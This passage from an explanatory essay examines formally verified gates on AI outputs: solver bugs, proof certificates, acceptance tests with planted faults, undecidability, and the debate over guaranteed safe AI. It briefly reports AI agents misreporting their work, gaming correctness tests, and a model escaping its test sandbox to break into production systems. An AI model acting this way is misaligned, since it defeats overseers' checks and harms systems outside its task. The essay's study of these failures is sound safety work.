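A stale fact is harder to spot afterward, because the log shows a correct rule, a plausible value and a correct calculation. The owner can test for it by pausing the gate after it reads the records but before it pays, changing the order, and then letting the gate continue. The gate should block the refund. The owner can also request two 80-dollar refunds on order 7 at the same time, and only one should go through. If the log records when the gate read each fact and when the payment was made, the owner can also look for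 long gaps between those times in normal operation.

### When the solver is wrong

This part doesn't apply to a gate that only evaluates finished tool calls. Other gates depend on hundreds of thousands of lines of solver code, which contains bugs.

In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a language model write programs that generate pieces of formulas. They inserted the pieces into formulas that had once triggered bugs, and compared the answers of Z3 and cvc5. About ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. The reports covered 35 crashes, six wrong assignments and four wrong verdicts. Most of the bugs affected only development versions, and eleven involved new or solver-specific features, so a builder can reduce the risk by using a released version and sticking to old, simple theories such as linear arithmetic. However, three of the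 bugs had been in Z3 for more than six years.

If the gate fails closed, a crash causes only a false rejection. The gate can catch a wrong assignment by substituting the values into the formula, much as Bierman and colleagues' checker does. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is the dangerous fault because it comes with no values to substitute. Philipp found one in Z3 in November 2026. The problem was to find a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and has four elements when joined with itself. The whole set is a solution, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". A second solver offers some protection, but not complete protection. Boolector and Bitwuzla, two related solvers, both returned wrong results because they interpreted the same construct incorrectly.

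A *certificate* is better protection. It is a proof that the solver writes out along with its answer, in enough detail for a simpler program to check it without searching. In the "then" branch of the refund program, for example, the solver has to rule out a refund above the limit. The relevant facts are:

- requested ≤ left
- r ≤ requested
- left + 1 ≤ r

Following the certificate, the checker adds the three lines. Everything cancels except 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so the three facts can't all be true.

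cvc5's *Proof format* describes Ethos, a program that can check the solver's proofs. If any step in a proof lacks a justification, Ethos returns "incomplete" instead of "correct". A gate should accept only "correct". For *Lean-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) had cvc5 produce about 21,500 proofs for standard problems. Ethos accepted 98% of them, but only 84% were both accepted and complete. Lean-SMT, which rebuilds each proof in the proof assistant Lean and relies on Lean's small core, accepted 71%, or 65% if only complete proofs count.

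The loss can be much smaller for program verification. *crush* (2026), another tool for Lean, proved 94.0% of the verification conditions in four benchmarks when it trusted the solver and 91.9% when Lean checked every proof. Philipp's system certified all 3,726 solver answers behind 20 verified programs, which took about as long as verifying the programs. Its certificate format was designed around this kind of code, so it may do worse on other programs.

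The program that checks a certificate may itself be wrong. Philipp found three existing checkers that accept proofs of false claims, including one that accepts a final step with no justification. For most certificates, Philipp's system therefore uses two checkers, each with its own correctness proof. Even a correctly checked certificate shows only that the answer is right for the formula the solver received. Philipp lists three bugs in the Rust verifier Verus that let it approve a false postcondition. In those cases the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable" and the certificate is valid, but the formula doesn't match the program.

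Good benchmark results cannot replace certificates. In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), a coding agent wrote an entire solver for equality with uninterpreted functions. It solved 7,468 standard problems, nearly as many as Z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494). The first version ignored "and" and "or", and a later one returned "unsatisfiable" for formulas that had solutions. The agent fixed such bugs by itself once it had failing examples, which came from random tests against an established solver. But of about 4,200 attempts to certify an "unsatisfiable" answer in Lean, only 285 succeeded. No certificate turned out to be wrong, and most attempts failed because Lean's automation gave up or ran out of time. Anyone who built a gate on this solver would still have to trust most of its important answers without certificates.

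### Accepting a gate and keeping it accepted

The owner can combine these tests into an acceptance procedure:

1. List every trusted part with its version and the reason for trusting it. Philipp's system keeps such a list for each program, and a tool reports an error if the code contains a shortcut that the list doesn't mention.
2. Run known violations through the deployed gate, from the model's output to the tool. The person who runs them shouldn't be the one who built the gate.
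3. Change one part of the gate at a time, for instance by replacing "≤" with "<", and confirm that at least one test fails.
4. Label random samples of accepted and blocked outputs from real use, and estimate p, a and b.

The samples can't replace the planted violations. At the 0.06% error rate in the first column of the earlier table, a sample of 1,000 accepted outputs would more likely than not contain no errors. For the refund gate, with 80 dollars left on the order, the planted cases might include:

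| Planted case | Expected result | Part tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of 0, 1, 80 and 81 dollars | Only 1 and 80 pass | Rule and its limits |
| An amount written as "010" | Blocked, or read the same way everywhere | Parsers |
| Refund records offline | Blocked | Handling of missing facts |
| Order changes between check and payment | Blocked | Freshness of facts |
| Solver crashes or runs out of time | Blocked | Failing closed |
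| "Every refund is 12,345 dollars" | Not proved | Premises |
| False proof of a satisfiable formula | Rejected | Certificate checker |
| Agent calls the refund tool directly | Refused | Complete mediation |

Philipp ran a larger exercise of this kind. The verified checkers stopped every false proof, but the ordinary software around them let planted faults through in six places. One important check ran only because the agents had instructions to run it, and nothing stopped a change that skipped it. In another case, an AI agent playing the attacker altered the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. The test therefore has to inspect the gate itself rather than rely on an agent's report. After repairs, the system stopped all the planted faults, but Philipp points out that this doesn't show it would stop the next variant.

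For each decision, the log should contain the model's original output and the parsed version, the facts with their sources and times, the rule and solver versions, the solver's answer, the verdict, the attempt number, and the call the tool actually executed. With these, someone can replay a decision and find the part that failed. The log can also be used to count how often each rule blocks something, since a rule that never blocks anything may be vacuous.

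The owner should repeat the planted cases after any change to the rules, parsers, tools, data or solver, including the solver's settings, and take new samples after a change of model or prompt. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports 6,661 runs with wrong assignments during a search for faster settings, most of them linked to a few options. The search rejected those settings because it checked each assignment. The owner should also permanently add every fault found in use to the planted cases, and it is sensible to keep some of the cases hidden from any AI agent that helps maintain the gate.

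## Why most open-ended output cannot be checked this way

Planted violations can expose a weak refund rule because the shop knows roughly what the rule should require. Much of what people ask language models for has no such rule. In refinement type notation, a good essay would have the type {e : text | good(e)}, a fair summary of a document d the type {s : text | fair(s, d)}, and harmless advice the type {a : text | harmless(a)}. A gate can't use these types until someone defines "good", "fair" and "harmless" in terms a program can evaluate.

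### Four obstacles

Sometimes no agreed predicate exists. Two experienced teachers can disagree about whether an essay is good because one looks for an original argument and the other for a clear structure. A school could replace "good" with measurable criteria, such as 600 to 800 words, three cited sources and no spelling mistakes. A gate can check all of these, but a dull essay can still pass. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a proxy may track what people want in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. A model that retries until its essay passes is optimizing for the proxy in this way.

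In other cases people agree on the predicate, but it refers to meaning or to the reader's situation. Most people would call a summary unfair if it left out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. Checking this would require knowing what the document means and what its readers will conclude. Similarly, the advice "Take the stairs instead of the lift" is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with a serious heart condition.

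Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm can depend on facts far outside the conversation. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

A predicate can also be clear but undecidable. "This program never pays more than 80 dollars" is an example, if the program can be written in any ordinary programming language.

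Finally, the facts may be unavailable. Suppose the shop refunds vases that arrive broken. The predicate is clear and simple enough to check with a single "if". But only the customer saw the vase come out of the box, so the shop's records don't show whether it was broken. A photo would help, though it might show a different vase. No solver can supply the missing fact, so the gate has to block the refund, ask for evidence or pass the case to a person.

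### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The 80-dollar limit shows why. For any program P that pays nobody, we can build a second program that runs P and then pays out 1,000 dollars if P finishes. The second program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker for the limit could determine whether every such P ever finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no procedure can do that.

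Gates are still possible, because the theorem applies to programs and not to a finished tool call or essay. Comparing a fixed text with a computable rule always ends, but nobody has the rule needed to check an essay.

Even for programs, the theorem only rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no every time. A gate can accept the programs it can prove correct and reject the rest, including some correct ones. The corrected PayQueue program passes such a gate because the model supplied the invariants the proof needs.

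The theorem also assumes a language that can express any computation. A solver can give a definite answer for each of *SOTERIA*'s loop-free plans if their conditions stay within a decidable fragment.

The main theorem of *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is that every fixed sound verifier has a complexity threshold above which it can't certify outputs that comply with the policy. An output's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem can't hold for every policy, since a verifier can confirm that a message starts with a capital letter however complex the rest is. Where the limit does apply, the verifier rejects compliant outputs, but because it is sound, it still never accepts one that breaks the policy.

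### Four workarounds, tried on medical advice

Suppose a clinic's chat assistant drafts this answer to a patient with a headache:

1. Your headache is probably caused by tension.
2. Take two tablets of drug D now and two more every six hours.
3. Drug D is safe with your other medicines.
4. See a doctor at once if your vision blurs.
5. There is nothing to worry about.

Drug D and its limits are invented. The clinic allows at most two tablets at a time and six in any 24 hours, with at least six hours between doses. Patients may not take D with drug W, a blood thinner. The gate can read these rules and the clinic's list of the patient's medicines.

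The table shows what four workarounds do with each sentence:

| Sentence | Fill in a form | Extract checkable claims | Use a classifier | Require evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Left out | Unchecked | An estimate at best | No proof available |
| 2. Dose | Rejected | Rejected, if the translation is right | Not needed | Rejected |
| 3. Other medicines | Checked against the list | Checked against the list | Not needed | Checked against the list |
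| 4. See a doctor | Fixed text | Unchecked | Can look for a warning | Source checked, relevance unchecked |
| 5. Nothing to worry about | Left out | Unchecked | Blocked if the classifier finds a warning sign | No proof available |

With a form, the model chooses a drug, a number of tablets n and an interval of h hours, and ordinary code writes the sentence. Doses every h hours mean up to ⌈24/h⌉ doses in 24 hours, where the brackets stand for rounding up. The type for drug D, with n and h as whole numbers, is

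{(n, h) | 1 ≤ n ≤ 2 ∧ h ≥ 6 ∧ n·⌈24/h⌉ ≤ 6}

The draft has n = 2 and h = 6. The dose and the interval are each legal, but the total is 2 × 4 = 8 tablets, so the gate rejects it. With h = 8 the total is 6, which passes. The gate only has to evaluate the rule, and the code can add a warning about blurred vision that a doctor wrote in advance. But the clinic loses any information the form has no field for. If the patient mentions falling off a bicycle that morning, the form may still offer a legal dose of D for what could be a head injury.

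The clinic could instead keep the prose and have a translator extract the claims that the gate can check, which here are sentences 2 and 3. The gate checks sentence 3 only for medicines on the clinic's list, so it would miss W if the patient got it elsewhere. The other three sentences reach the patient unchecked, including "There is nothing to worry about", which could do the most harm by persuading someone with a head injury to stay at home. The method also can't detect a *missing* warning, because there is no sentence to extract. If the screen labels the whole answer "checked", the patient will probably assume that all five sentences were checked. The translator can also make mistakes, and guarding against them can mean withholding many correct answers, as ARc's strictest setting did with 85% of them.

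A learned classifier can stand in for a predicate that nobody can define. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some logics allow neural networks as predicates, so that a system can learn the meaning of a concept from examples. The clinic could train two networks on messages and answers that doctors have labeled, and then require

warning_sign(message) ⇒ ¬reassures(answer)

where ¬ means "not". A solver can treat both networks as black boxes and prove that the software never sends an answer the second network labels as reassuring when the first one reports a warning sign. But the clinic wants to avoid reassuring a patient who really *has* a warning sign, and the proof is only as good as the classifiers. Suppose that, among dangerous answers, the first network misses the warning sign 5% of the time and the second misses the reassurance 3% of the time. Up to 8% of the dangerous answers then get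 through, and a proof about the formula can't reduce that figure.

The error rates may also be higher on unfamiliar cases. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a substitute for human judgment can match every past judgment it learned from and still differ from people on new cases. If the model can retry, it may also find wordings that the classifier misjudges.

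The remaining workaround is to make the model supply evidence or a proof with its answer. For the dose, this could be the calculation above, which would expose the mistake. For sentence 3, it could be the interaction-table entry for each medicine on the patient's list. For sentence 4, the gate could require an exact quotation from an approved leaflet. Ordinary code can confirm that the leaflet contains the quotation, but not that it applies to this patient. Nothing in the records could prove sentences 1 and 5, so a strict gate would remove them, even if they were true and the patient would have liked to hear them.

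A proof also needs true premises to establish its conclusion. Ganguly and colleagues included medical questions in the tests of their solver-using models, but a solver can't check whether a premise about a disease is true.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs to much more ambitious systems, using a three-part approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The warehouse robot's gate is a small example. Its world model is the braking equation, its specification is that the robot never drives into a stationary obstacle, and its certificate is the proof about stopping distance.

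Dalrymple and colleagues start with the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridge engineering offers a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They would also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

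They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks with every step, as does an agent's chance of an error-free run, so a long plan requires a very accurate model.

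They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that such an AI would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, where nobody could inspect it.

### The case against, and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the necessary models, specifications and data will not be available soon for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion holds in the world only as far as those symbols describe the world correctly. Formal verification helped rule out bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it didn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk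 to software.

Biology is much harder to model. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot answer that might misinform people, it isn't even clear which part of the world to model, because the user could post the answer online or put it in a political speech. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Even with a valid proof, a user can't confirm that the proof describes the system they're connected to over the internet.

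A commenter on Dickson's post fairly calls parts of it a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. But some of their examples are much broader, such as a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. Nobody has such a model, and nobody has yet defined "precisely" and "effective" as predicates. Dickson's objection therefore applies in full to this agent, and to the claim that a headache is caused by tension.

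Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, even though no method can verify arbitrary software. He also argued that the physics of everyday life is known and that engineering fields already have formal models. An untrusted AI could find a design and a proof, and a trusted program could then check the proof with little computation.

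Another commenter accepts that one can prove things about a program's own behavior, such as that it never writes outside its memory or never drives two motors against each other. But one can't prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might affect. In a later comment, Omohundro describes a narrower goal of protecting software, cryptography, hardware and social mechanisms against attacks by AI.

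The two sides have fairly close views on software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers could compete if they gave up generally capable AI for verified tools.

The disagreement is much wider when the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could contain a set of possible behaviors for each person, and that the verifier could show that the AI is safe for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology and be sure it left nothing out. In the case of the clinic's answer, if the set includes everything a patient might do, it includes misreading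 "two tablets" as "twelve", and the verifier has to reject almost any advice about medicine. If the set leaves out that misreading, the clinic needs evidence that patients won't make it, and the guarantee depends on that evidence.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but describes world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build.

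The main public test of the idea is probably Safeguarded AI, a program funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the program was changing course because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that it no longer needed to fund specialized AI for its proof tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

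By May 2026 the program had a new director, Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes an updated plan that moves £18 million from training models to building tools and starts with cybersecurity. The original plan aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The program still aims to reach medical devices and energy systems later. Ammann suggests that for scientific models of climate or epidemics, the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency.

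Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Anyone who didn't produce a proof will also need good reason to believe that it describes the system in question. Dickson had raised both problems in 2024. Faster progress in AI has therefore helped the advocates find proofs, but has helped much less with what the critics emphasized.

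Krentsel and colleagues divide that part into the *requirement gap*, between what people want and the written requirements, and the *model gap*, between the real world and the model used for checking. In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent made the program about six times faster by having it regenerate the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, and the program passed every correctness test. The requirements did not say that the program must keep whatever data users supply, and the test data was unlike real data.

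They argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. One reason is that people often discover what they want only when they see a result. A manager may realize that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. The world can also differ from the model of it in ways nobody has noticed. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in its test environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The testers had assumed that the environment was isolated, and a proof based on that assumption could have been logically valid without preventing the break-in.

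In a bounded domain, both gaps can be closed. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that must return (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of 8-bit inputs. The requirement is exact, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs. But this check covers only the arithmetic, so the circuit could still be too slow or use too much power.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) also argues that even if a verifier approves an AI's behavior under a fixed model, the AI's picture of the world may be wrong, and continued interaction may lead it into stable but harmful habits. This is a serious problem for a proof about the AI itself. It matters less for a gate that checks every output, because the gate doesn't rely on the AI's beliefs, but the gate's world model can be wrong too.

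For AI agents, the survey by Dantas and colleagues identifies specification as the main bottleneck. On the PDDL benchmark mentioned earlier, 96.1% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote had valid syntax, but most had the wrong meaning. GPT-4o is old, and newer models probably do better. Only 8 of the survey's 38 studies were mainly about specification, compared with 15 about verification. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than a long software task can require.

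Dantas and colleagues also looked for an approach that never accepts a violation, accepts everything that complies, works at large scale, captures the intended meaning and leaves the agent useful. They found none that did all five. The open problems they rank highest include translating requirements into formulas without changing their meaning, and enforcing safety over whole plans instead of single actions. Better translation would help with rules that people can already state in words, such as the clinic's limits on drug D, but it would not give two teachers a shared definition of a good essay.
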